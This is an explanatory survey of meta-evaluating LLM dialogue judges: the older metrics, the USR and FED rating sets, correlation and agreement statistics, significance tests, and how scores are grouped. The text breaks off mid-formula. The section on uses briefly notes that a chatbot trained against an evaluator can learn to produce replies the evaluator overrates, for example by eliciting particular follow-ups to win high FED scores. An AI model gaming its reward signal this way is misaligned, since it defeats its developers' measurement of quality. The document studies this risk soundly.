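# How well LLM judges agree with human ratings of dialogue quality

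## Dialogues, human ratings and automatic judges

An LLM judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, used to grade text. In dialogue evaluation, it gives a numerical score to a chatbot's reply or to the whole conversation, a task researchers used to give to human raters. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can produce thousands of ratings in an afternoon. To find out whether the model's ratings are reliable enough to use, researchers have people and the model grade the same conversations, then compare the scores.

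In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) used a short conversation about astrology to instruct their raters. One speaker asks whether the other believes in the zodiac and what their star is. The other answers that their religion has no star, and returns the question. The first speaker then remarks that it is funny that the Soviet Union sent a spacecraft to Venus. Mehri and Eskenazi scored this last remark 3 out of 3 for naturalness, because a person might well say it, and 1 out of 3 for maintaining context, because it ignores the conversation so far.

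Each speaker's contribution is a turn, and the whole conversation is a dialogue. Raters score named qualities, called aspects, separately, each on its own scale. Naturalness and maintaining context are two examples. Raters usually score overall quality too, often from 1 to 5. Suppose three people give the Venus remark overall scores of 1, 2 and 2. Because people differ, researchers use the average, here about 1.7, as the human score. An LLM judge given the same conversation outputs 3.

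One such gap means little, since the judge may score every reply too high. Two more replies to the same question fit that pattern. "Yeah, it was back in 1975", which makes no sense, gets 1.0 from the people and 2 from the judge, and a reply about reading horoscopes for fun gets 3.3 and 4. The judge scores each of the three replies about a point too high but puts them in the same order as the people do, and many of these comparisons measure order. Researchers call this kind of test meta-evaluation, because it tests an evaluator, which is any automatic method that gives a text a quality score, whether an LLM judge or something older. The result is usually a correlation, and the next section gives the formulas. Roughly, an evaluator with a correlation of 1 orders every pair of replies as the people did, one with a correlation of 0.5 gets about two in three pairs right, and one with a correlation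 of 0 gets half right, the same as chance.

### From reference replies to reference-free evaluators

Automatic grading is older than large language models. Chatbot researchers first borrowed metrics from machine translation and summarisation. These metrics measure how many words the machine's text shares with a reference, an example answer written by a person. BLEU, from translation, computes the share of words and short word sequences in the machine's text that also occur in the reference, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how much of the reference appears in the machine's text.

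Scoring a reply by the words it shares with a reference reply works badly for dialogue, because a remark can have many good answers. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to the emergency services. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?" The reply "Was anything stolen?" is just as sensible but shares only one word with the reference. "I will send someone right away" shares none and is arguably the best of the three.

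*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared automatic metrics with human ratings. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated replies from 1 to 5, using 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five candidate replies to each. On Twitter the best overlap score was BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and pairs, with a correlation of 0.36. That fell to 0.20 when the researchers removed punctuation and common words such as "the", so even this modest correlation depended partly on matches unrelated to meaning. On Ubuntu no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. The exact figures are rough, because a hundred replies per corpus is a small sample. But disagreement among the raters does not explain the low correlations, since the ratings from two random halves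 of the group correlated at about 0.95.

Word-overlap scores are also easy to exploit. Mehri and Eskenazi made a single reply from the ten most frequent tokens in a corpus of conversations, mostly words like "the" and "that" plus punctuation, and used it to answer every message. It beat a trained chatbot by 3.6 points on F-1, another overlap score.

An obvious fix is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues paid crowd workers to write four extra replies for each of 6,740 conversation openings, and scored a chatbot's reply against whichever reference it matched best. In a test on 100 of the openings, BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That is a real improvement, but it took a lot of writing. The correlation is still weak, and no list of references can cover every reasonable reply.

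The other option is to drop the reference. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) defines an evaluator as a function f(c, r, g) that returns a score s, where c is the conversation so far, r is the reply and g is a reference written by a human. An evaluator is reference-free if it needs only c and r. Human raters see the conversation and the reply and give each item a score q. The evaluator's performance is the correlation between s and q across all items.

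Early reference-free evaluators relied on models that could not follow an instruction to rate quality, so they had to infer it indirectly. Mehri and Eskenazi's USR evaluator uses several signals. One language model estimates how probable each word of the reply is, as a proxy for natural wording. Another, trained to tell a conversation's true next reply from a random one, estimates whether the reply belongs to the conversation. A regression then combines the signals into one overall score.

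The same two researchers took a more inventive route a little later. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, used a chatbot that Microsoft had trained on Reddit threads and computed how likely it was to answer a given reply with "Wow! Very interesting" or with "That's really boring". Their evaluator, FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), adds up the log-probabilities of the positive follow-ups and subtracts those of the negative ones:

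score = Σ log P(positive follow-up | c, r) − Σ log P(negative follow-up | c, r)

The metric needs no reference reply and no rated examples. Its scores correlated at 0.21 with people's overall ratings of single replies and at 0.44 with their ratings of whole dialogues. It barely worked for consistency, which Reddit users seldom comment on.

An LLM judge can be prompted to rate an aspect directly, without an indirect measure. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) used a prompt that describes the rating task, defines the aspect and its criteria, gives the text, and ends with a request for the rating. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they averaged 20 sampled answers, much as one averages human ratings. Changing the aspect means changing a sentence of the prompt, whereas USR needed a new component and FED a new set of follow-ups.

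### The two most used sets of ratings

Most of the comparisons in the following sections rest on two collections of human ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi published in 2020. They used the names USR and FED for both their evaluators and the ratings they collected to test them. From here on, "Topical-Chat" means the ratings from the USR paper, and "FED" means the ratings from the DialoGPT paper.

| | Topical-Chat | FED, single replies | FED, whole dialogues |
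|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 360 replies to 60 conversations | 372 replies | 124 dialogues |
| Who wrote the replies | One language model at four settings; humans | Meena, Mitsuku, humans | Meena, Mitsuku, humans |
| Ratings per item | 3, by dialogue researchers | 5, by crowd workers | 5, by crowd workers |
| Aspects | Understandable, natural, maintains context, interesting, uses knowledge | Interesting, engaging, specific, relevant, correct, semantically appropriate, understandable, fluent | Coherent, recovers from errors, consistent, diverse, topic depth, likeable, understanding, flexible, informative, inquisitive |
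| Scale for aspects | 1–3; 0–1 for understandable and uses knowledge | No, somewhat, yes; no or yes for understandable | No, somewhat, yes; no or yes for consistent |
| Scale for overall quality | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

Topical-Chat was originally a corpus of about 11,000 conversations in which pairs of people chat about a topic, with a few interesting facts to draw on. For the ratings, Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 openings from it and collected six replies to each. Four came from a single Transformer, small by later standards, run with four different rules for picking the next word. The fifth was the human speaker's actual reply, and the sixth was a new one that a person wrote for the study. Raters also saw the fact each reply was supposed to use, which is why one of the aspects they rated is "uses knowledge".

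Six dialogue researchers rated this corpus and a second one, with five of them working on Topical-Chat. They first rated a trial batch, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the instructions. Many later papers report these ratings as naturalness, coherence (originally "maintains context"), engagingness (originally "interesting") and groundedness (originally "uses knowledge"). Some also count 300 replies where others count 360. Mehri and Eskenazi themselves left out the 60 original human replies when they tested evaluators, because the overlap metrics needed those replies as references.

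The replies differ widely in quality. On the 1–5 scale, the four machine settings averaged between 2.3 and 2.8, the original human replies 4.25 and the newly written human replies 4.8. An evaluator that could only tell the new human replies from the machine's would already correlate clearly with the ratings. The spread also explains why METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, did almost as well as USR when Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics. METEOR's correlation with overall quality on Topical-Chat was 0.39, and USR's was 0.42. Yeh and colleagues' explanation is that weak chatbots produce replies full of irrelevant words, which word overlap can catch. In a different rating set, where better systems replied to everyday small talk, METEOR's correlation fell to 0.01. METEOR's 0.39 is therefore a sensible baseline for an LLM judge's overall correlation on Topical-Chat.

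FED started from real conversations that Google had released alongside Meena, its experimental 2020 chatbot. Mehri and Eskenazi took 40 conversations with Meena, 44 with Mitsuku, an older rule-based chatbot, and 40 between two people, one of whom played the part of the system. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who did not know which system they were rating, rated three of the system's replies in each conversation and then the conversation as a whole. If one of the five ratings for an item was far from the others, the researchers dropped it before averaging.

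The original FED paper reports 372 replies and 124 dialogues. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) and many other papers list 375 and 125, which add up to the 500 samples that Yeh and colleagues give for FED. The difference is too small to affect any result. The FED chatbots are better than the Topical-Chat model, and their ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Meena's replies averaged 4.2 out of 5 overall and Mitsuku's 3.8. Both collections predate ChatGPT, and a later section discusses how their age affects the results.

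### What people do with the results

The most direct use of human-rated conversations is to choose a judge. Someone with conversations to grade can try several models and prompts on the rated set and keep the combination whose scores correlate best with the human ratings. Chiang and Lee compared prompt wordings for ChatGPT in this way and recommended making the model explain its ratings.

Developers then usually use the chosen judge to evaluate chatbots. They average its scores for each system, or show it two replies and ask which is better. These two methods can disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, that a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4 and still prefer the second in a direct comparison.

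A ranking can look convincing even when the evaluator hasn't been checked against human ratings. Liu and colleagues scored five systems on the Ubuntu conversations with a metric that compares word meanings. One system scored 0.58 and another 0.13, with error margins of 0.003. But the metric's correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the gap was no evidence that people would prefer the first system.

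Evaluators are also used to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning, an evaluator scores a chatbot's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Mehri and Eskenazi point to a 2017 experiment that did this with an evaluator trained to tell human replies from machine ones, and note that it did not check the evaluator against human ratings. An evaluator's errors do more harm in training than in ranking, because random errors partly cancel when averaged over many replies, but a chatbot in training can learn to produce the replies its evaluator overrates. Mehri and Eskenazi warned that a model could get high FED scores by trying to elicit particular follow-ups.

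By 2023, LLMs had also begun to supply the reference ratings against which judges are tested. Zhang and colleagues wanted ratings of the same aspects across twelve datasets. Where human ratings were missing, they had GPT-4 rate each item five times, to save the cost of crowd workers. GPT-4 supplied only the specificity scores for Topical-Chat. The ratings they used for FED were all human, but GPT-4 supplied every score for the other five of their six sets of whole dialogues, so correlations on those five sets measure agreement with GPT-4.

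## Correlation coefficients and what they leave out

Suppose people and an LLM judge have scored the same five conversations for overall quality, from 1 to 5.

| Conversation | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge score | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge minus human | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge rank | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

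The judge never scores a worse conversation above a better one, but its scores are 1.2 points too high on average and match the human score only on E. The three usual correlation coefficients are all near 0.9 for these scores. That is a fair result for using the judge to rank conversations, but using it to flag every conversation that people would score below 3 would miss both A and B, because it never gives a score below 3.

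### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With x for the human scores, y for the judge's, and bars for averages:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

For the five conversations, r is 5 / √(10 × 2.8), or about 0.945. Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset, and dividing by the spreads removes the scale, so r would be the same if the judge added two points to every score or multiplied them all by 20. But r depends on the spacing of the scores, and one extreme score can change it a lot. A judge that scored the five conversations 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5 would rank them correctly but have an r of only 0.75.

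Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. Items with the same score share the average of the places they occupy. B and C tie for second and third place in the judge's ranking, for example, so each gets a rank of 2.5. For this judge, ρ is 9 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.949. The unevenly spaced judge would have a ρ of 1, since only order counts. For the same reason, ρ is no lower for a judge that scores a dreadful conversation only slightly below a mediocre one.

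Many texts give a shortcut for ρ, with d for the difference between an item's two ranks and n for the number of items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) prints this shortcut formula, which is exact only when there are no ties. Here the error is negligible (0.950 instead of 0.949), but it can be large when there are many ties. For example, if a judge gives every conversation the same score and the human scores have no ties, the shortcut gives a ρ of exactly 0.5, however many conversations there are. Computing r on the averaged ranks avoids this problem.

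Kendall's τ-b works on pairs of items:

τ-b = (C − D) / √[ (C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ) ]

Kendall's τ-b is (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)), where C counts the pairs that people and the judge put in the same order and D counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. Tₓ counts the pairs tied only in the human scores, and Tᵧ those tied only in the judge's. For example, five conversations make ten pairs. If eight are in the same order, none are reversed, and only the judge ties the other two, τ-b is 8 / √(8 × 10), or about 0.894. Reversing a pair lowers τ-b by the same amount whether the two conversations are neighbours in the human ranking or its best and worst.

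When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. If scores are normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of about a third, which gives the previous section's rule of thumb that a correlation of 0.5 means about two in three pairs are in the right order.

τ is usually lower than ρ on the same data. *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of speech models that converse with several people at once, reports both for its LLM judges. The judge Gemma-4-31B had a ρ of 0.898 and a τ of 0.787 against human scores. A reader who compares a τ from one paper with a ρ from another will therefore tend to underrate the evaluator reported with τ.

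### Measuring the size of the errors

Two simple averages capture what correlation leaves out:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |judge − human|

signed bias = (1/n) Σ (judge − human)

In the example, the bias and the mean absolute error are both 1.2 because the judge never scores too low. They differ when errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that scores half the conversations a point too high and the other half a point too low has a bias of 0 and a mean absolute error of 1.

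*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports correlations and errors for two small open models from 2024. The models graded 300 single answers, not conversations, from 0 to 100, and nine people graded the same answers. The Pearson correlation with the human averages was 0.275 for Llama-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B, which makes the two look about equally weak, but their errors differed much more. Llama's scores were on average 23.0 points above the human averages, with a mean absolute error of 27.7. Qwen's were 9.5 points above, with a mean absolute error of 18.6.

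A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. If the judge in the example scored every conversation one point lower, it would match people on C and D, and its mean absolute error would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. All three correlations would stay the same, which is why researchers who only want a ranking can tolerate a constant bias. But calculating the correction requires human ratings, and it may be wrong for a new set of conversations.

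When scores are labels or a few whole numbers, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree exactly, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. In the example, pₒ is 0.2. Each human score occurs once, so any score the judge gives has a one-in-five chance of matching. That makes pₑ 0.2 as well, so kappa is zero even though the judge's r is 0.945.

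The correction for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose people label 95 of 100 conversations safe. A judge that labels all 100 safe agrees with them 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) makes this point about safety judges and warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate their consistency.

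Unweighted kappa counts a 4 in place of a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 in place of a 5, which is harsh for ordered ratings. It also tends to fall as the number of categories grows. Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*, report an inter-annotator kappa of 0.28 for Vietnamese conversations rated from 1 to 5. When they merged the five ratings into three groups, kappa rose to 0.46.

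Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κw = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that people scored i and the judge scored j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that mismatch. Linear weights use the gap |i − j|, and quadratic weights use its square. In the example, the average gap is 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 expected by chance, so linear kappa is 0.25. The average squared gap is 2, compared with 4 expected by chance, so quadratic kappa is 0.5. The same ten scores have a kappa of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 depending on the weights, so a kappa reported without its weights is hard to interpret.

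Quadratic kappa is also closely related to Pearson's r:

quadratic κw = 2 · covariance / (human variance + judge variance + bias²)

Dividing the numerator of r by n gives the covariance. Bias appears only in the denominator, so it can only lower the result. In the example, the result is 2 / (2 + 0.56 + 1.44), or 0.5. Without the bias term, 1.44, it would be 0.78.

A single number still can't show which scores a judge gets wrong. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) tested judges that scored Russian texts 0, 1 or 2. They reported Spearman correlations, mean absolute errors and a confusion matrix, which counts how often each human score coincides with each judge score. Such a table shows when a judge overuses the middle of the scale. They found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to give a 1 rather than a 0 or 2.

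### Ties, narrow ranges and constant scores

In the example, the judge's ρ and τ-b are below 1 only because of ties, since it reverses no pair. Ties are common with LLM judges because a single answer on a 1–5 scale can take only five values, whereas the average of three human ratings on that scale can take 13.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the effect using six collections of rated texts, including the ratings from the USR paper. GPT-4 Turbo tied in 45% of comparisons when it gave one score from 1 to 5, and in 22% when the scale ran from 0 to 100. Averaging ten sampled answers, as Chiang and Lee did with twenty, reduced the ties to 18% and 2%. The average Pearson correlation with human ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.55 on the short scale and from 0.55 to 0.58 on the long one. Part of that gain probably comes from averaging out the model's randomness. Gao and colleagues also found that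 Kendall's τ-b hardly changed as the number of possible scores grew, while r and ρ usually rose.

Correlation also depends on how much the conversations differ in quality. If A and B drop out of the example, the human scores are 3, 4 and 5 and the judge's are 4, 5 and 5. The mean absolute error falls from 1.2 to 0.67 because the two worst errors are gone, yet r falls from 0.945 to 0.866. This effect is called restriction of range. A judge whose random errors are as large as the real differences in quality between conversations would have an r of about 0.71. If the conversations were half as varied and the errors stayed the same size, r would be 0.45.

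Real rating sets vary in this way. On Persona-Chat, the second corpus in the USR paper, the average human score for "understandable" is 0.96 out of 1, and the human scores tie in 84% of comparisons. On Topical-Chat, the average is 0.67 and 33% of comparisons tie. An evaluator could be equally good at spotting unintelligible replies in both corpora and still get a much lower correlation on Persona-Chat, which has so few of them.

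Correlations also depend on how researchers choose the texts. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021), Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared two sets of human ratings of news summaries. One team had drawn its summaries at random. The other had deliberately mixed high-scoring and low-scoring summaries, and the correlations between metric scores and human ratings were generally higher on its set. Deutsch and colleagues think the mixed set was easier to score and less like the summaries that systems normally produce.

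If a judge gives every item the same score, r is undefined because the scores have no spread and the formula divides by zero. The same is true of ρ and τ-b. This happened in a 2025 study by Njifenjou and colleagues, who had open models write conversations in many languages, then asked GPT-4o and volunteers to rate a sample in five of those languages. GPT-4o gave every conversation that people had rated a 5 for toxicity, meaning harmless, so the correlation came out as "not a number".

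The human ratings averaged 4.70, which puts GPT-4o's mean absolute error at 0.30. The researchers took the similar averages as a sign that people and the model agreed the conversations were mostly harmless. That is a reasonable description of the conversations but weak evidence that GPT-4o can detect toxicity, since a program that always printed 5 would have done equally well. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 0.74, which is too large for an average of 4.70 if every rating was a 4 or a 5. People must therefore have found some conversations at least a little toxic, and GPT-4o gave those a 5 too. To test a toxicity judge, researchers need a set with enough toxic conversations.

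### How precise a correlation is

A correlation computed on 125 conversations is an estimate of what the evaluator would achieve on a much larger number of similar ones. Deutsch and colleagues give the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval. For Spearman's ρ it is:

limits = tanh[ arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 · √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(n − 3) ]

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1, where correlations have little room to vary, and tanh converts back. With a ρ of 0.5 and 125 dialogues, arctanh(0.5) is 0.549 and the margin is 0.188. The limits are therefore 0.361 and 0.738, which convert back to 0.35 and 0.63. So a ρ of 0.5 on the whole-dialogue part of FED could come from a mediocre evaluator or a fairly good one. For Pearson's r, the margin omits the factor √(1 + ρ²/2), which makes the interval slightly narrower.

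This formula assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped, and ratings that pile up at one end of a scale aren't. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. A program draws 125 dialogues at random from the original 125, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the correlation on that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these correlations form the interval.

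With 5,000 such samples, Tiwari got intervals for r of 0.15 to 0.41 for Llama and 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the correlations give no basis for choosing between the two models. The intervals for the mean absolute error do not overlap, at 25.7 to 29.9 for Llama and 17.0 to 20.5 for Qwen. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the 300 answers included three to each question and the bootstrap treated them as unrelated.

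Deutsch and colleagues split summarisation systems and source articles into halves, computed 95% confidence intervals for an evaluator's correlation with human ratings on one half, and checked whether its correlation on the other half fell inside. It did so 58% to 73% of the time when they resampled only the articles, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and articles. For dialogue, this suggests that an interval based on resampling conversations alone is too narrow when the evaluator will later grade new chatbots.

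Papers often report instead that a correlation is "statistically significant", which usually means only that a correlation at least that far from zero would be unlikely if the true one were zero. The p-value is that probability. Njifenjou and colleagues found an r of 0.245 between GPT-4o's and people's ratings of fluency in conversations, with a p-value of about 0.0001. A weak correlation can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough.

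### Comparing two evaluators

When two evaluators grade the same conversations, their correlations with human ratings can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap. Much of the sampling error is shared, because a sample that happens to be easy raises both correlations. A test of the difference should therefore account for how strongly the two evaluators correlate with each other.

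The Williams test does so with three correlations. Call the evaluators' correlations with people r₁ and r₂, and their correlation with each other r₁₂:

t = (r₁ − r₂) · √{ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [ 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³ ] }

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

The larger t is, the less likely it is that a gap of that size arose by chance. With more than about 60 items, a t above 2 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

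*MultiTalk* reports all three correlations for its 100 rated samples. Gemma-4-31B's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.898, Qwen3.5-27B's correlated with human ratings at 0.846, and the two judges' ratings correlated with each other at 0.847. The formula above gives overlapping intervals for the correlations with human ratings, 0.84 to 0.94 for Gemma and 0.77 to 0.90 for Qwen. However, the Williams test gives a t of 2.23 and a p-value of about 0.03, so Gemma probably does agree with people more closely than Qwen does. The p-value is approximate because the test was designed for Pearson correlations and these are Spearman correlations.

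The same gap is much weaker evidence of a difference between the judges at the lower correlations common in dialogue evaluation. If the two judges' correlations with human ratings had been 0.500 and 0.448, with everything else unchanged, t would be 1.07 and p about 0.29.

Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a case where they knew the answer. They took ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches, and made a worse copy that scored each summary using only a random share of its words. The Williams test almost never identified the original as better. They also applied the test to 231 comparisons between translation metrics, whose correlations with human judgments averaged about 0.9, and found 81 significant differences. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three differences were significant.

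They recommend a permutation test, which did best in the same experiment. It has four steps:

1. Put both evaluators' scores on a common scale and compute the gap between their correlations with people.
2. For each item, toss a coin, and on heads swap the two evaluators' scores.
3. Compute the gap again with the swapped scores.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled gap is larger than the real one.

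If the evaluators are equally good, swapping their scores shouldn't matter, and the real gap will look like the gaps from shuffled scores. The share counted in the last step is the p-value. The test works for r, ρ and τ-b, and doesn't require normally distributed scores.

Gao and colleagues tested 32 evaluators in pairs to see which coefficient separates them best, then averaged the p-values. With all items pooled, the average was 0.107 for Pearson's r, 0.118 for Spearman's ρ and 0.125 for Kendall's τ-b. This gives Pearson a small advantage, but a lower p-value doesn't prove that the test identified the better evaluator, and r is more sensitive to extreme items. There is little reason not to report both r and ρ.

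### Why many published gaps may be noise

The next table shows what can be concluded from samples of various sizes. The last column gives the smallest difference between two evaluators' correlations with human ratings that would be significant in a Williams test. It assumes that those two correlations average 0.5 and that the evaluators correlate at 0.6 with each other.

| Items | 95% interval for a ρ of 0.5 | Smallest significant gap |
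|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 125 | 0.35 to 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 360 | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.05 |

Many of the gaps in correlation that papers present as progress are too small to be statistically significant. For example, Yeh and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between METEOR and USR on Topical-Chat. With 300 replies, that gap would not be significant even if the two evaluators correlated at 0.9 with each other.

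Small samples can also hide real differences between correlations. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) had two people and two LLMs, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate replies in 20 dialogues. Williams tests showed no significant differences among the correlations between people and LLMs, and Zhang and Traum concluded that the evaluations were statistically indistinguishable. For one system's replies, though, the correlations ranged from 0.07, between one person and DeepSeek-R1, to 0.35, between the other person and o1. With only 20 dialogues, the tests could easily miss even a gap of 0.3, so the result doesn't establish whether the LLMs are interchangeable with people.

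Comparing many evaluators also produces false positives. Twenty evaluators make 190 pairs, so even if all were equally good, a threshold of 0.05 would produce nine or ten "significant" differences on average. Deutsch and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They tested ten families of summarisation metrics and found that only QAEval and BERTScore improved on ROUGE in several of their settings.

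Choosing the best of many judges or prompts on one rated set inflates the winner's measured correlation with human ratings. Suppose twenty judges all have a true ρ of 0.5 and each is tested on 125 dialogues. If their sampling errors were independent, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.62. The inflation is smaller when judges are tested on the same dialogues, as they are in practice, but the winner's published correlation is still likely to be too high. Retesting the chosen judge on dialogues that weren't used to select it gives a fairer estimate.

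## Comparing replies, conversations or chatbots

Two papers can test the same judge on the same ratings and correctly report very different correlations. The correlation depends on whether people rated single replies or whole conversations, and on how the researchers grouped the scores before correlating them. Papers often don't distinguish between these two choices. For example, the term "turn-level correlation" indicates that people rated single replies, but not how the researchers grouped the scores.

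### Rating a reply or a whole conversation

A turn-level rater reads the conversation so far and scores the next reply, while a dialogue-level rater reads the whole conversation and scores the chatbot's performance throughout. *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) describes a competition that tested evaluators at both levels, because an evaluator can do well at one and badly at the other.

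The FED ratings show how much the level matters. These are the average overall scores that people gave, from 1 to 5:

| | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole dialogues | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |

In FED, people rated Meena's individual replies above the human speakers' and Mitsuku's about level with them. But when they rated whole dialogues, the humans beat Meena by half a point and Mitsuku by a point and a half. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a weaker reply can sometimes lead to a better conversation. They give a similar explanation for why newly written human replies outscored the original speakers' replies on Topical-Chat: the new writers were trying to produce one good reply, while the original speakers cared more about the conversation as a whole. Sampling may also contribute to the difference in FED, where conversations average about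 14 utterances, roughly seven of them from the system, and people rated only three of those.

A chatbot can also give acceptable replies that add up to a poor conversation, for example by asking a friendly new question every time and never following up on the answer. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) accounts for this in its coherence scale. It tests AI coding agents that fix software problems by talking to a simulated user. An agent scores 3 if each of its turns follows from the earlier messages and its turns together steer the conversation towards a solution, 2 if it meets one of these conditions, and 1 if it meets neither. A turn-level rater could check the first condition but would need the whole conversation to check the second.

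Researchers still often estimate a conversation's score from its replies, usually by taking the mean. Suppose a chatbot gets five 5s and then a 1 for insulting the user. The mean is 4.3, which few people would give that conversation. *Soda-Eval* (2024) uses the minimum instead, because a conversation with a critical error is unlikely to be good. But most of the paper's conversations then scored 2, so the minimum did little to distinguish them.

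The best evidence on averaging reply scores uses human ratings of the replies, so an evaluator's mistakes can't affect the result. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) compared people's ratings of replies with their ratings of whole conversations. The mean reply rating correlated reasonably well with conversation scores from outsiders, but not with those from the users themselves. Later replies also had more effect on the conversation score than earlier ones, whereas a plain mean weights all replies equally.

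Information about the whole conversation seems to improve predictions of how experts rate it. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) reports on models trained to predict whether experts would call a conversation good or bad. Using only combined reply-level signals, the model reached an F1 (a classification score with a maximum of 1) of 0.73. Adding conversation-level signals raised it to 0.81.

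Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *DynaEval*, combined the reply scores of three older evaluators by taking the mean, sum, maximum and product. No combination correlated above 0.29 with the overall FED dialogue ratings, while their own evaluator, which scores the whole conversation at once, reached 0.48. This is weaker evidence against combining reply scores than it looks, because none of the three evaluators correlated above 0.20 with people's ratings of single replies.

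### Four ways to group the scores

Suppose chatbots A and B each reply to the same two opening messages, and people and a judge score the four replies.

| | A, opening 1 | A, opening 2 | B, opening 1 | B, opening 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge score | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Gao and colleagues distinguish four ways to correlate such scores. Let xᵢⱼ be the human score for chatbot i's reply to opening j, and yᵢⱼ the judge's score for the same reply. There are N chatbots and M openings, and c is any correlation coefficient. The subscript after each brace shows which indices the list runs over.

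global = c({xᵢⱼ}ᵢⱼ, {yᵢⱼ}ᵢⱼ)

input level = (1/M) Σⱼ c({xᵢⱼ}ᵢ, {yᵢⱼ}ᵢ)

item level = (1/N) Σᵢ c({xᵢⱼ}ⱼ, {yᵢⱼ}ⱼ)

system level = c({x̄ᵢ}ᵢ, {ȳᵢ}ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ and ȳᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ yᵢⱼ

| Grouping | What it compares | Spearman's ρ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All four replies in one list | 0.6 |
| Input level | Different chatbots' replies to the same opening | 1 |
| Item level | One chatbot's replies to different openings | −1 |
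| System level | The chatbots' average scores | 1 |

The judge scores B above A on both openings, so the input-level correlation is 1. It also gives the two chatbots the same averages as people do, 1.5 and 4.5, so the system-level correlation is 1 too. But it puts each chatbot's own two replies in the wrong order, so the item-level correlation is −1. The global figure reflects both the correct ranking of the chatbots and the wrong ranking of each one's replies. This judge would be good for choosing between A and B, but worse than chance at finding B's weaker replies.

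The global correlation also depends on how far apart the chatbots are. Pearson's r is easier to work with here. If g is the gap between the two chatbots' average scores, and nothing else in the example changes, then:

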